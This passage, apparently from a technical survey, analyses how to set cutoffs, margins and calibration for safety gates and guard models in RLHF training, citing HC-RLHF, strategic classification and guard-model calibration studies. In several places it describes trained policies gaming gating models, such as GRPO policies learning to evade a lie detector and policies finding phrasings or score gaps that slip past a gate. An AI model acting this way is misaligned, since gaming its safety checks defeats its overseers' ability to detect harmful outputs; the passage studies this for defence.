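Suppose an output is bad with probability p, a false pass costs c_FP and a false block costs c_FB. Passing the output has an expected cost of p × c_FP, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_FB. Blocking is cheaper when

$$p>\frac{c_{FB}}{c_{FB}+c_{FP}}$$

If a false pass and a false block are equally bad, the cutoff is 0.5, the usual nominal boundary. If a false pass is nine times as bad, the gate should block above 0.1, and if it is 99 times as bad, above 0.01. On a log-odds scale such as Safe RLHF's cost, the margin is the natural logarithm of how many times worse a false pass is, so a ratio of nine gives a margin of 2.2. Doubling the ratio adds only 0.7 to the margin, so a rough estimate of the ratio is often good enough.

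The rule also shows how much worse a false block would have to be than a false pass for an existing cutoff to be the best choice. Llama 2's gate blocks untagged responses with a safety score below 0.15. If the scores were calibrated probabilities of safety, the gate would block only responses with a harm probability above 0.85, which is the best cutoff if a false block is 5.7 times as bad as a false pass. However, the same score may mean a lower harm probability on ordinary prompts, where harmful responses are rarer.

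The rule assumes that the scores are calibrated, that every false pass is equally harmful, and that the cutoff does not change which outputs the model produces. The last assumption can hold for a filter on a finished model, but it generally fails for a training gate. For example, if the cutoff is 0.1, a prompt's outputs with a harm score of 0.08 pass the gate, and 8% of them are bad before training. If each bad output gets Δ more reward than each acceptable one, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a bad output by exp(Δ/β). With Δ = 0.5 and β = 0.1, that factor is 148, so about 93% of these outputs are bad after training.

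To satisfy the rule after training, the designer would have to add Δ/β to the log-odds margin. In this example the margin grows from 2.2 to 7.2, which puts the cutoff at a harm probability of about 0.00075. Few gating models are likely to be reliable at such low probabilities, and the designer rarely knows how much reward the misjudged outputs can receive. If every passing output receives the same reward, Δ is zero and the original cutoff needs no correction.

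### Candidates who can raise their scores

Strategic classification is the study of classifiers that people try to game. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that uses the number of books in a household to predict a child's success. Parents who learn of the rule can buy books that nobody reads.

Hardt and colleagues model this as a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury publishes a classifier, and the Contestant sees it and may then change his features at a cost. The Contestant wants to be accepted while keeping that cost low. The Jury wants to classify people correctly according to their original features, so it has to choose a classifier that still does this after they change them.

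A simple case shows how this produces a margin. Suppose that candidates above a score of 0.5 deserve to pass, passing is worth 1 unit of effort, and raising the score takes 5 units of effort per point. A candidate will then raise their score by at most 0.2. With a cutoff of 0.5, everyone above 0.3 would get in. With a cutoff of 0.7, only candidates who started at 0.5 or higher would get in, so the gate again separates the two groups correctly.

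The margin depends on the value of passing as well as the cost of moving. Hardt and colleagues label rejection −1 and acceptance 1, so acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection. At the same cost of moving, candidates could then raise their scores by 0.4, and the cutoff would have to be 0.9.

The stricter cutoff burdens acceptable candidates who start between 0.5 and 0.7. One who starts at 0.6 must give up 0.5 to pass, and one who starts at 0.5 must give up the full value of passing. If acceptable candidates are spread evenly from 0.5 to 1, two fifths of them bear this burden, and the average loss over all acceptable candidates is 0.2.

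In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) call this average the social burden and prove that it is unavoidable under broad conditions. They assume that larger improvements to one's features take more effort and that worsening them takes none. Under these assumptions, the most accurate cutoff after candidates respond is at or above 0.5, and any cutoff that is more accurate than 0.5 also imposes a higher burden. Raising the cutoff past the most accurate one does not improve accuracy, and the burden continues to rise. Milli and colleagues recommend choosing a cutoff between 0.5 and the most accurate one, depending on how much the burden matters in the setting. They also show that the burden can fall more heavily on disadvantaged groups, and that this gap grows as the institution becomes more accurate.

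The calculation is easy here because the cost of 5 per unit is separable, meaning that it depends on the difference between a value for the new features and a value for the old ones. Hardt and colleagues found efficient, nearly optimal methods for separable costs. For general costs, they proved that even approximating the best classifier is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can do it unless P = NP, which is widely believed to be false. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that no polynomial-time algorithm can find even local optima in general unless the complexity classes P and PLS are equal.

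A rough cost estimate can still be useful. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, using an approximate model of what spammers lose when they change a message. Their classifier was more accurate than a standard one even when that model had significant errors and there was little gaming.

### What a policy pays to raise its score

A policy in training resembles the Contestant because it moves toward outputs that pass. The KL penalty for moving depends on the coefficient β and on how often the reference model already produces high-scoring bad outputs. If a group makes up a share s of the reference model's outputs to a prompt, moving all the policy's probability to that group incurs a penalty of β log(1/s). For a group that makes up 1% of the outputs, the penalty is 0.46 at β = 0.1 and 0.046 at β = 0.01.

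We can convert these numbers into a penalty per unit of score if we know how quickly bad outputs become rarer as their score rises. Suppose they become ten times rarer with each increase of 0.1. At β = 0.1, the penalty is then 2.3 per unit of score, so a reward of 1 for passing offsets the penalty for an increase of 0.43. At β = 0.01, it offsets the penalty for an increase of 4.3, which is more than the whole range of a score between 0 and 1. By this calculation, no cutoff on that scale would be strict enough, although the policy has no reason to use those bad outputs if acceptable ones pass more easily and receive the same reward.

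How hard it is for the policy to cross a given margin also changes during training. The policy may need many samples to find a phrase or format that misleads the gating model, but once training has reinforced it, the policy can easily reuse it on other prompts. How easily the policy finds one depends on the training algorithm. With the same lie detector, Cundy and Gleave's GRPO policies learned to evade detection, while their DPO policies mostly did not. The designer therefore can't measure the difficulty per unit of margin before training and expect it to stay the same.

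Another difference is that every change in the strategic model is cosmetic, whereas a policy that raises an answer's score from 0.6 to 0.7 may have made the answer safer, in which case the higher cutoff has worked as intended. The policy may also have added needless warnings or removed useful detail, which would correspond to the burden on acceptable candidates in the strategic model.

### Bounds from a sample of bad outputs

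A Neyman–Pearson cutoff doesn't require the designer to assign weights to the two errors. The designer sets the highest tolerable false-pass rate and chooses the loosest cutoff that stays within it. This blocks as few acceptable outputs as possible at that rate, but it may still block many if the gating model separates acceptable from unacceptable outputs poorly.

To set the cutoff, the designer collects bad outputs, scores them and sorts them by score. Suppose the designer has 1,000 bad outputs and wants at most 1% of all bad outputs to pass the gate. To have 95% confidence that the true rate is within this limit, the designer can let only the four safest-looking outputs in the sample pass. Letting ten pass would match the limit on this sample, but the cutoff varies slightly from sample to sample, and in roughly half of all samples the true rate would be above 1%.

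The strictest version blocks every bad output in the sample. If the true false-pass rate is r, the probability that none of n independent bad outputs passes is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives

$$r=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. With no false pass among 100 bad outputs, the designer can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3%. A bound of 1% takes about 300 bad outputs and a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000. If only 2% of a model's outputs are bad, finding 300 of them means labelling about 15,000 outputs.

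The bound also holds if the designer uses the same sample to set the cutoff, placing it just beyond the safest-looking bad output in that sample. It does not hold if the designer tries several gating models and keeps whichever one happened to have no false passes. The designer then needs a new sample or a correction for the number of models tried.

Either way, the bound applies only to outputs from the distribution that produced the sample. A bound that was correct for the starting policy can fail after training. In the batch of 1,000 outputs, training lowered the strict gate's detection rate from 90% to 55%.

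Repeating the measurement after training can be difficult because a successful policy produces few bad outputs to test. If one output in 1,000 is bad, collecting 300 bad ones requires about 300,000 outputs. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) shows that this scarcity can also make a good verifier look bad. The paper studied tasks with two requirements, such as a correct answer in the right format, and a verifier for only one of them. On mathematics problems, training raised the share of correctly formatted answers from 42% to 98%. Nearly all the remaining failures were then wrong answers in the right format, which a format verifier cannot identify.

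Cieślak and Łubiński measured the verifier by its AUC, the probability that it scores a random success above a random failure. The AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.51, about chance. Yet the verifier could still tell successes from badly formatted answers almost perfectly, and even a perfect format verifier would have fallen to 0.52. They recommend auditing each verifier on failures of the property it checks, and keeping such failures in its retraining data. For a safety gate, this means keeping bad outputs from earlier policies, though the false-pass rate on those outputs may differ from the rate on the current policy's outputs.

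### HC-RLHF

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) presents HC-RLHF, an extension of Safe RLHF that uses a statistical bound to set the margin during training and then tests the finished policy. The method applies to the average cost, so it calculates a stricter budget rather than a stricter cutoff on each output.

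The method divides the prompts into a training set and a held-out safety set. It trains a policy for helpfulness on the first set, subject to a pessimistic cost constraint:

$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}[C]+K\,\hat{\mathbb{S}}[C]\le\tau,\qquad K=4\,\frac{t_{1-\delta,\,B-1}}{\sqrt{B}}+2\,\frac{t_{1-\delta,\,n_s-1}}{\sqrt{n_s}}$$

The first two terms are the average cost of sampled responses and K times their standard deviation, and τ is the designer's limit, normally zero. B is the batch size, n_s is the number of held-out prompts, and δ is the tolerated probability of returning an unsafe policy. The t terms come from Student's t-distribution, which is used to calculate the uncertainty of an average. Chittepu and colleagues chose the multipliers 4 and 2 because they balanced safety and helpfulness well in experiments. The inflated margin is meant to compensate for the overconfidence that comes from repeatedly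 adjusting the policy on the same data.

For a batch of 128 responses, 4,000 held-out prompts and δ = 0.1, K is about 0.5. If the costs have a standard deviation of 6, HC-RLHF's margin is about 3, so the average cost must be about −3 or lower to meet a limit of zero. Safe RLHF's later rounds use a fixed offset of the same size, but HC-RLHF's margin changes with the spread of the costs.

Including the spread makes it harder for very safe responses to compensate for unsafe ones. In the earlier example, where two responses have costs of −10 and 5, the average is −2.5 and the standard deviation is 7.5. At K = 0.5 the pessimistic cost is 1.25, so the pair fails. It would pass if the safe response's cost fell to −15, so a safe enough response can still compensate for an unsafe one.

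After training, the algorithm samples the finished policy's responses to the held-out prompts and calculates an upper confidence bound on their average cost. If the bound is at most zero, it returns the policy. Otherwise, it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer may go back to the original model. (The published pseudocode leaves τ out of this test, which makes no difference when τ is zero.) With 4,000 prompts and a standard deviation of 6, an average of −0.12 is enough to pass. The much larger margin in training makes the policy more likely to pass, but only the test supports the guarantee.

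Chittepu and colleagues prove that their algorithm has at most a δ probability of returning a policy whose average cost is above the limit. The algorithm can return such a policy only if the upper bound it calculates is below the policy's true average cost, and the t-test limits how often this happens. The proof assumes that the sample average is normally distributed, which is a good approximation for large samples. If costs have known upper and lower limits, Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound without that assumption. The guarantee also requires deployment prompts to come from the same distribution as the held-out prompts, so it does not cover users who change their requests to get around the model's training.

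A larger weakness is that the cost model's zero is as arbitrary as that of Llama 2's helpfulness model, because Chittepu and colleagues trained the cost model only on comparisons between responses and left out the loss terms that fix the zero point in Safe RLHF. The guarantee limits the cost model's average output but does not limit that model's errors or the share of harmful responses.

The experiments used Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2-3B. On all three, HC-RLHF produced fewer responses with a positive cost than Safe RLHF did, and between 97% and 99% of its responses had a cost on the safe side. When both methods gave safe responses, the reward model preferred HC-RLHF's in 70% of cases for Llama 3.2-3B and 92% for Qwen2.5-3B. A GPT-4 model also compared the two methods, with these results in percent:

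| Model and criterion | HC-RLHF wins | Ties | Safe RLHF wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B, safety-related prompts | 28 | 55 | 17 |
| Llama 3.2-3B, helpfulness | 55 | 15 | 30 |
| Llama 3.2-3B, harmlessness | 46 | 25 | 29 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, safety-related prompts | 35 | 45 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, helpfulness | 57 | 14 | 29 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, harmlessness | 49 | 18 | 33 |

The helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons used only 100 prompts, so the harmlessness advantage could partly be chance. Chittepu and colleagues report a similar trend for Qwen2-1.5B but give no figures for that model's GPT-4 comparisons.

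HC-RLHF is meant to return an unsafe policy with probability at most δ. In 30 runs on Qwen2-1.5B with δ = 0.1, each using a resampled set of 1,000 training examples, it never returned one. By the rule of three, zero failures in 30 independent runs give a 95% upper bound of about 10% on the failure rate, which is only just enough to support the guarantee. Every policy also passed the safety test, so the experiment doesn't show whether the test would reject an unsafe one.

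In another experiment, with Llama 3.2-3B, HC-RLHF met all five limits tested (0, −4, −7, −9 and −12), while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. Each result comes from a single run, and Safe RLHF had no extra margin to absorb errors in training. Giving Safe RLHF a fixed offset similar in size to HC-RLHF's margin would show whether the statistical calculation adds anything beyond a stricter limit.

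### Guarantees for the final policy

HC-RLHF's guarantee covers the final policy because the safety test uses responses from that policy. A Neyman–Pearson cutoff calculated before training has no such guarantee, however large the sample, because the sample comes from the starting policy. The cost-ratio rule has the same limitation, and the strategic calculation predicts how a policy will react without measuring the reaction.

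A designer can test a gated policy in a similar way after training, by sampling one response to each of n new prompts and having people or an independent judge label every response. If none is harmful, the 95% upper bound on the policy's overall rate of harmful responses is again about 3/n, or 0.1% for 3,000 prompts. This test requires no sample of bad outputs and does not depend on the gating model's scores. But the labels must be accurate, and the bound applies only to the average rate over prompts, so the rate on a rare topic could be much higher.

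The confidence level applies to one planned test. Suppose a policy fails, so the designer tightens the cutoff, then trains and tests another policy. If each test has a 10% chance of accepting an unsafe policy, the chance that at least one of five independent tests does so can reach 41%. Reusing the held-out prompts also causes a problem, because the designer has then chosen the cutoff partly on the test data. It is safer to use new prompts for each attempt and divide the tolerated error among the planned attempts, for instance 2% for each of five.

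### Limits at the point of overoptimization

As a policy's average score from a reward model rises, its true quality often improves at first and then declines. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) use the term "proxy point" for the score at which true quality peaks, and propose it as a limit on the policy's average score. A gate's designer can also use the proxy point to judge how high safety scores can rise before further increases stop corresponding to safer outputs.

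The researchers trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write the next line of everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the line's wording matched the original, and the other measured whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question. In place of human ratings, they evaluated the text by averaging several other measures of its quality and diversity. When they trained policies on each reward separately, this average rose and then fell in both cases.

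Because the two rewards were correlated, the best combination of limits differed from the two separate peaks. Moskovitz and colleagues found the best combination by fitting a surface to evaluation scores at different combinations of the rewards. They then trained policies to stay as close as possible to the original model while bringing each average reward to its limit. An adjustable weight on each reward became positive when the average was too low and negative when it was too high.

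Policies trained this way scored better in evaluation than policies trained on a fixed weighting of the rewards, and their scores held up better when training lasted three times as long. Setting the limits 10% below the proxy points sped up early progress but lowered the final score. Setting them 10% above the proxy points also gave worse results, because the policy kept raising its rewards after they had stopped tracking quality. Limits from the combined surface worked better than those from the two separate peaks.

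Finding the limits took ten training runs and repeated access to the true evaluation. Moskovitz and colleagues also tested a search that adjusts the limits during a single run. It performed well with much less computation but sometimes settled on a local optimum. They caution that the range of reasonable limits in their task was small. The experiments used one dataset and a model far smaller than current ones.

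A later test with larger models was less favourable. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Alpaca-7B with reward models of 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters and used a larger reward model as the measure of true quality. One of their baselines limited the reward to the level at which earlier runs had begun to overoptimize. The reward stayed near that level, but true quality continued to change. They conclude that the reward model's score alone may not be enough to identify when overoptimization begins. They were comparing this baseline with their own method, but the result is easy to explain, since many different policies can have the same average score.

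Their measurements also suggest why the relationship between score and quality changes. They used a model of the reward model's training data to check whether every token (a word or part of a word) in a response was possible in its context. When every token was possible, the smaller reward models agreed with the larger one on 76% of comparisons. Agreement was 58% for other responses, which became more common as training continued. A limit measured on one series of policies may therefore be wrong for a policy that reaches the same score with a different kind of output.

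The most direct way to choose a gate's cutoff is to train several policies with different cutoffs and compare their harmfulness and helpfulness on an evaluation not used in training. This measures how the policy responds to the cutoff, which the other calculations have to assume. The result may not carry over to another gating model, because each has its own errors. *The Perfect Blend*, a paper on training with several judges, similarly argues that a uniform point for stopping training early is impractical when each reward model may have different flaws.

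## Calibration near the cutoff

The cost-ratio rule gives the wrong cutoff when the scores are not calibrated, even if the model ranks outputs well. Ranking depends only on whether bad outputs get higher harm scores than acceptable ones, so changes that preserve the order of the scores don't affect it. For instance, raising every score to the power 0.3 turns 0.15 into about 0.57, and cubing every score turns it into about 0.003, but neither changes the ROC curve or the AUC.

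If the cutoff stays at 0.15, it blocks every output whose original score was above 0.002 when applied to the inflated scores, which could be nearly all of them. When applied to the cubed scores, it blocks only outputs that originally scored above 0.53. A designer who knew about the change could undo its effect by moving the cutoff to 0.57 for the inflated scores or 0.003 for the cubed scores. A Neyman–Pearson cutoff adapts automatically because it depends only on the order of the scores.

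Real guard models can also rank well but classify poorly at a fixed cutoff. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) compared the F1 scores of 13 guard models, including their own LLaDA-Guard, at a cutoff of 0.5. They measured ranking by the area under the precision–recall curve, which covers all possible cutoffs and equals 1 for a perfect ranking. On responses from the Safe RLHF dataset, the smallest ShieldGemma model had an area of 0.91 but an F1 of only 0.26. Since its ranking was good, the low F1 must come mainly from harmful responses that scored below 0.5. On ToxicChat, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard ranked prompts better than LLaDA-Guard (0.90 against 0.85) but had a lower F1 (0.69 against 0.78).

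### Expected calibration error

The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, calculate it from each prediction's confidence, which is the probability that the model gives to its own verdict. They sort N predictions into M bins of equal width by confidence, then compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct verdicts:

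$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here B_m is the set of predictions in bin m, acc is the share of them that are correct, and conf is their average confidence. An ECE of 0.10 means confidence and accuracy differ by 10 percentage points on average.

ECE weights each bin by the number of outputs in it, so it can be low even when scores are badly calibrated in a range that contains few outputs. For example, suppose 950 of 1,000 outputs are clear cases with perfectly calibrated scores. The other 50 have a harm score of 0.15, but 40% of them are harmful. The model is 85% confident that these outputs are harmless and is right about 60% of them, a gap of 25 points, yet the ECE is only 0.0125. A gate with its cutoff at 0.2 would pass all 50, including 20 harmful outputs, compared with the seven or eight expected if the scores were calibrated.

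The formula also puts outputs from opposite ends of the scale in the same bin, because harm scores of 0.1 and 0.9 both have a confidence of 90%. Suppose 20% of the outputs at 0.1 are harmful and all of the outputs at 0.9 are. The verdicts are then 80% and 100% correct. With equal numbers of each, the bin's accuracy is 90%, so the ECE is zero even though outputs near a cutoff of 0.1 are harmful twice as often as their score implies.

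For a gate, it is more useful to measure the harm rate among outputs that score close to the cutoff. If 5% of outputs score that close, a random sample of 200 contains only about ten of them. Estimating a harm rate of about 10% to within 5 percentage points takes roughly 140 labels from that range, so the designer should use scores to choose which outputs to label.

### How well guard models are calibrated

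In 2024, Liu and colleagues tested nine guard models on 12 datasets and found them generally overconfident. On one set of test prompts, Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts with 90% to 100% confidence. The lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) of any model was 14.4% on prompts and 11.4% on responses. A model's probabilities could be unreliable even when its verdicts were accurate. On prompts that contained jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safety training), WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9%.

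Calibration also depended on which model had written the response. Llama Guard's ECE was 10.5% on responses from Llama 2 and 49.4% on responses from Solar. WildGuard's ranged from 9.2% to 37.3% across the ten models tested. A gating model calibrated on the starting policy's responses may therefore be badly calibrated on the final policy's responses.

A common remedy for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides the model's log-odds by a constant, T. Values of T above 1 move every probability toward 0.5. The model's verdicts stay the same because no probability crosses 0.5, but if the gate's cutoff is set away from 0.5 as a safety margin, scaling changes which outputs it blocks. With T = 2, an output that scored 0.1 now scores 0.25, and a gate with its cutoff at 0.1 blocks everything that originally scored above 0.012. A designer who recalibrates a gating model therefore needs to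 check the cutoff again, even if the model's accuracy is unchanged.

Liu and colleagues chose each model's temperature on one small dataset and applied it to the others. This lowered the average ECE on responses for eight of the nine models, mostly by one to three percentage points. It raised the ECE of MD-Judge, which had been the best calibrated, from 11.4% to 14.5%. They concluded that no single method fully fixed miscalibration.

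LLaDA-Guard, by Lek and colleagues, scores a text by the difference between its estimated log-probability if its label were "safe" and if its label were "unsafe". Most guard models instead read the text and predict a one-word verdict. Across seven datasets, LLaDA-Guard's average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.0875, compared with 0.1384 for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard in strict mode.

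The improvement over older models is smaller. Llama Guard 3, from 2024, had an average ECE of 0.0951 in the same comparison. The three datasets of responses are closest to what a reward gate scores. On these, LLaDA-Guard averages 0.070 and Qwen3Guard 0.089, both higher than WildGuard (0.069) and a 5-billion-parameter Granite Guardian (0.065). On one of the three, BeaverTails, Qwen3Guard is better calibrated than LLaDA-Guard (0.120 against 0.142).

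Lek and colleagues also measured the overconfident-error rate, the share of all examples that a model misclassifies with more than 90% confidence. LLaDA-Guard had a low rate and a low ECE, while Qwen3Guard was substantially worse on both. For a gate, these errors are bad outputs with harm scores below 0.1 and acceptable outputs with scores above 0.9. Moving the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.1 blocks none of those bad outputs, so the rate roughly indicates how many mistakes such a margin cannot fix, although it does not separate false passes from false blocks.

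A model can make many confident errors and still have a moderate ECE. Llama Guard 4's average ECE was 0.127, slightly lower than Qwen3Guard's. But its negative log-likelihood, which penalizes confident mistakes most heavily, was 1.69, compared with 0.48 for Qwen3Guard and 0.33 for LLaDA-Guard.

The same score can also mean different things on different prompts. Lek and colleagues took 250 safe responses and paired each with a safe prompt and then with an unsafe one. Qwen3Guard's average probability that the response was unsafe was 0.39 higher with the unsafe prompt, and LLaDA-Guard's was 0.10 higher. Scores from ShieldGemma and NemoGuard, which use separate instructions for judging prompts and responses, hardly changed. With a guard model like Qwen3Guard, a single cutoff is therefore stricter on prompts that look harmful, and may block refusals and other safe answers to them.

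One solution is to use a separate cutoff for each predicted outcome. Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *MLE-World*, where a gate decides whether to run a machine-learning program or trust a model's prediction of its result. To keep errors among the trusted predictions at about 15%, they needed a confidence of 0.90 for predicted successes but only 0.83 for predicted failures. They caution that these estimates come from a fixed set of programs and do not fully reflect the scores that arise when an agent searches for better programs.

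### Clusters and gaps in the scores

Moving the cutoff changes little when few outputs score between the old and new values. If only 10 of 1,000 outputs have harm scores between 0.1 and 0.9, tightening the cutoff from 0.9 to 0.1 blocks at most 10 more. Tightening it from 0.1 to 0.01 could block hundreds more. For a very confident guard model, the number of additional outputs blocked is therefore a better measure of a margin than the difference in score. Llama 2's safety model, by contrast, gave more than a few outputs scores between 0.15 and 0.5.

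Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight-Anchored Policy Optimization*, describe an extreme case. Their gate decides when to help a policy with a mathematics problem by replacing one of its attempts with a correct solution from a stronger source. If S of the policy's N attempts succeed, the problem's score is

$$c=\frac{1+S}{2+N}$$

and the gate gives help when c is below the cutoff. With eight attempts, c can only be 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. Every cutoff above 0.1 and up to 0.2 has exactly the same effect, which is to help only when all eight attempts fail. A cutoff of 0.21 also helps whenever exactly one attempt succeeds. Wu and colleagues therefore choose the number of successes at which help should stop and put the cutoff halfway between the two neighbouring scores.

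Their gaps follow from the formula, so training can't fill them. A gap in a guard model's scores has been observed only for the outputs tested so far, and a policy may learn to produce outputs that score inside it. If it does, the designer will have had almost no data for checking calibration there. Many of the lies told by one of Cundy and Gleave's GRPO policies had intermediate scores of this kind.

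A policy may also cross a gap in one step. Lek and colleagues revealed test prompts to several guard models a tenth at a time and recalculated the score after each step. Scores often jumped from low to nearly certain when a suspicious phrase appeared, though LLaDA-Guard's scores changed more gradually. If rewording one phrase in an output can reverse such a jump, the output can move from the blocked cluster to the passing one without scoring near the cutoff, and a margin inside the gap would not stop it.

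### How scorer bias changes a budget

Han also studied what miscalibration does to a budget on the average harm probability, enforced with an adjustable multiplier. Let h be the true rate of harm, and let the scorer's average be h + b, where b is its bias. If the multiplier settles somewhere between zero and its cap, the scorer's average must equal the budget, ε. The true rate is then

$$h=\varepsilon-b$$

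With a budget of 0.10, a scorer that overstates harm by 0.04 leads to a true rate of 0.06, and one that understates it by 0.04 leads to 0.14.

The multiplier can also end up at zero if the true rate is already at or below ε − b, and the budget then has no effect. It ends up at its cap if training cannot bring the true rate below ε − b, and the outcome then depends on the cap instead of the budget. This must happen if the scorer overstates harm by more than the budget, because ε − b is then negative. The analysis ignores random variation between batches and does not depend on how well the scorer ranks responses.

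To test these predictions, Han changed Jev's probabilities without changing their order. He used the changed probabilities only for the penalties and the budget estimates, and kept the original ones in the basic reward. The budgets for harm and for refusals of benign prompts were both 0.10. The multipliers in the table come from one run of each kind, and the last column is an average over three runs.

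| Scores used for the budgets | Average harm score | Harm multiplier, end | Refusal multiplier, end | Held-out harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflated (power 0.3) | 0.46 | 10 | 10 | 7.1% |
| Raw | 0.16 | 1.42 | 0.45 | 7.5% |
| Recalibrated | 0.25 | 1.84 | 0 | 5.8% |
| Deflated (cubed) | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 12.2% |

In all three runs with inflated scores, both multipliers rose to their cap of 10. Harm was 7.1%, which looks acceptable but might have been different with another cap. With deflated scores, the budget switched off in every run, and harm was no lower than the 11.0% average without a budget.

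Han recalibrated the scores with an isotonic map, a non-decreasing step function fitted to another model's labels. The recalibrated scores led to less harm than the raw scores in two of the three runs and about the same in the third. Part of the improvement may come from a stricter effective budget, because the recalibrated harm scores averaged 0.25 on labelled responses held out from fitting, while the true rate according to the labels was 0.21.

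### Recalibrating an open scorer

Recalibration helped more with a scorer built from a frozen, openly available model, Qwen3.5-4B. The scorer ranked harmful responses almost as well as Jev, with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.90. But its average refusal probability on benign prompts was 0.18, while the labelled rate was 0.02. With a refusal budget of 0.10, the target ε − b was −0.06, which no policy can reach. The refusal multiplier rose to between 1.5 and 3.0, although the policy refused only about 2% of benign prompts. The growing penalty for refusing seems to have counteracted the penalty for harm.

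Without a budget, the trained policies gave harmful answers to 8.9% of the held-out adversarial prompts. The budget with raw scores lowered this to 7.6%, and recalibrating the scores lowered it to 4.8%, improving the result in each of three runs. On HADES, a set of attacks that Han used in neither training nor calibration, the same three rates were 28.9%, 23.6% and 12.8%. Refusals of the 100 held-out benign prompts rose from 1.3% without a budget to 4.0% with recalibration, though they were at most 2% on a larger set of 400.

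In single runs with a different version of the training algorithm, raw scores gave 12.7% harm. Recalibrating only the refusal scores reduced it to 8.1%, only the harm scores to 8.7%, and both to 7.1%. Han also tried raising the refusal budget to 0.26, which cancels the refusal bias of 0.16, but harm was still 9.5%.

The harm scores needed correction because their bias changed during training. The scorer understated harm by 0.24 early in training, but by only 0.02 on average over a whole run. The refusal bias was much steadier, between 0.14 and 0.18 in every quarter of the run. A map fitted only to the starting policy's responses would have corrected the harm scores for a bias that later disappeared.

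Han therefore fitted the maps to responses from all stages of an earlier run without a budget. About 200 labels per question were enough to reduce the average bias to about 0.01. In a later run that used the maps, the corrected estimates stayed within 0.03 of the labelled rates from step 20 onward. This works only if the earlier run contains responses similar to those the new run will produce. That is less certain if the new reward changes the policy in a different way.

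Errors in the labels also carry over into the maps. Han used the same model to label responses for the maps and to evaluate the trained policies, which could make the maps look better than they are. Maps fitted to another model's labels worked nearly as well, with 6.6% harm compared with 6.1% in the same kind of run. A human annotator who checked 200 responses without seeing the model's labels mostly agreed with them, but the labelling model had flagged only 72% of the responses the annotator considered harmful.

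### From a budget to a gate

Han's penalty is the harm probability itself, so his experiments have no cutoff on individual outputs. But they show that changing the probabilities without changing their order can make a safety limit ineffective. The same can happen to a gate, since a fixed cutoff may block nearly every output if the scores are inflated and far too few if they are deflated.

A gate depends on the calibration of scores close to its cutoff. The formula ε − b does not carry over, because a gate has no multiplier that responds to an average. If a scorer gives clearly safe outputs 0.05 instead of 0.01, the average bias rises, but a gate at 0.1 still passes them all. A scorer with no average bias may still understate harm near the cutoff and overstate it elsewhere. The 200 labels that corrected the average in these experiments might cover too few outputs near a gate's cutoff to correct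 the error there.

A known order-preserving distortion in the scores is easier to correct for a gate than for a budget. Whether an output passes a gate depends only on which side of the cutoff its score falls, so the designer can move the cutoff and leave the scores alone. A budget's penalty depends on the size of each score, so Han had to change the scores.

Recalibrated scores can also be worse for comparing outputs. An isotonic map gives the same value to a whole range of raw scores, so it removes the differences between outputs in that range. When Han used the recalibrated Jev scores in the basic reward as well as the penalties, harm in one run was 7.0% instead of 5.7%. A gate that gives a fixed reward for passing doesn't depend on such comparisons. But under a rule like Llama 2's, where the safety score is the reward below the cutoff, the designer could use recalibrated scores to decide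 which outputs pass and raw scores to reward those that fail.

### Bad outputs that rank as safe

Recalibration cannot change the order of the scores, so it cannot let a cutoff reject a bad output while accepting the acceptable outputs that rank below it. In the four-group example, the misjudged harmful answers have a safety score of 0.60 and the borderline safe ones have 0.45. An isotonic map never decreases, so at best it gives both groups the same value. The harmful group makes up 5% of the reference model's outputs and the safe group 30%, so that value is 30/35, or about 0.86.

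The new scores are perfectly calibrated, since 86% of outputs with a score of 0.86 are safe. But the gate must now either pass both groups or block both. If it passes them and rewards helpfulness, only 45% of outputs with a score of 0.86 are safe after training at β = 1, and 10% at β = 0.5. Perfect calibration on the starting policy therefore does not protect against a false-pass region.

Refitting the map after training would lower the shared score to 0.45 or 0.10. A gate with its cutoff at 0.5 would then block both groups, including the borderline safe answers. Only a gating model that ranks the two groups correctly can pass one and block the other. Ranking them correctly requires new information about the outputs, for example from a second model or from retraining on the misjudged answers.

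### False alarms after optimization

Making a model safer can also change what a high harm score means. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, using a 1.4-billion-parameter language model and Perspective API, a classifier that estimates the probability that a text is toxic. They used three methods to reduce toxicity: removing training documents with high Perspective scores, sampling up to four continuations until a separate classifier accepted one, and steering the model's internal activations away from toxic text.

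At least three people rated each of 300 continuations per model. Since most continuations had low scores, Welbl and colleagues included more high-scoring ones and corrected for this when calculating averages. The methods reduced toxicity according to the human ratings. For the original model, people were also more likely to call a text toxic when its Perspective score was higher. After strong detoxification, however, most continuations that scored above 0.75 were false alarms. The share of false alarms grew as the researchers used stronger methods or combined several.

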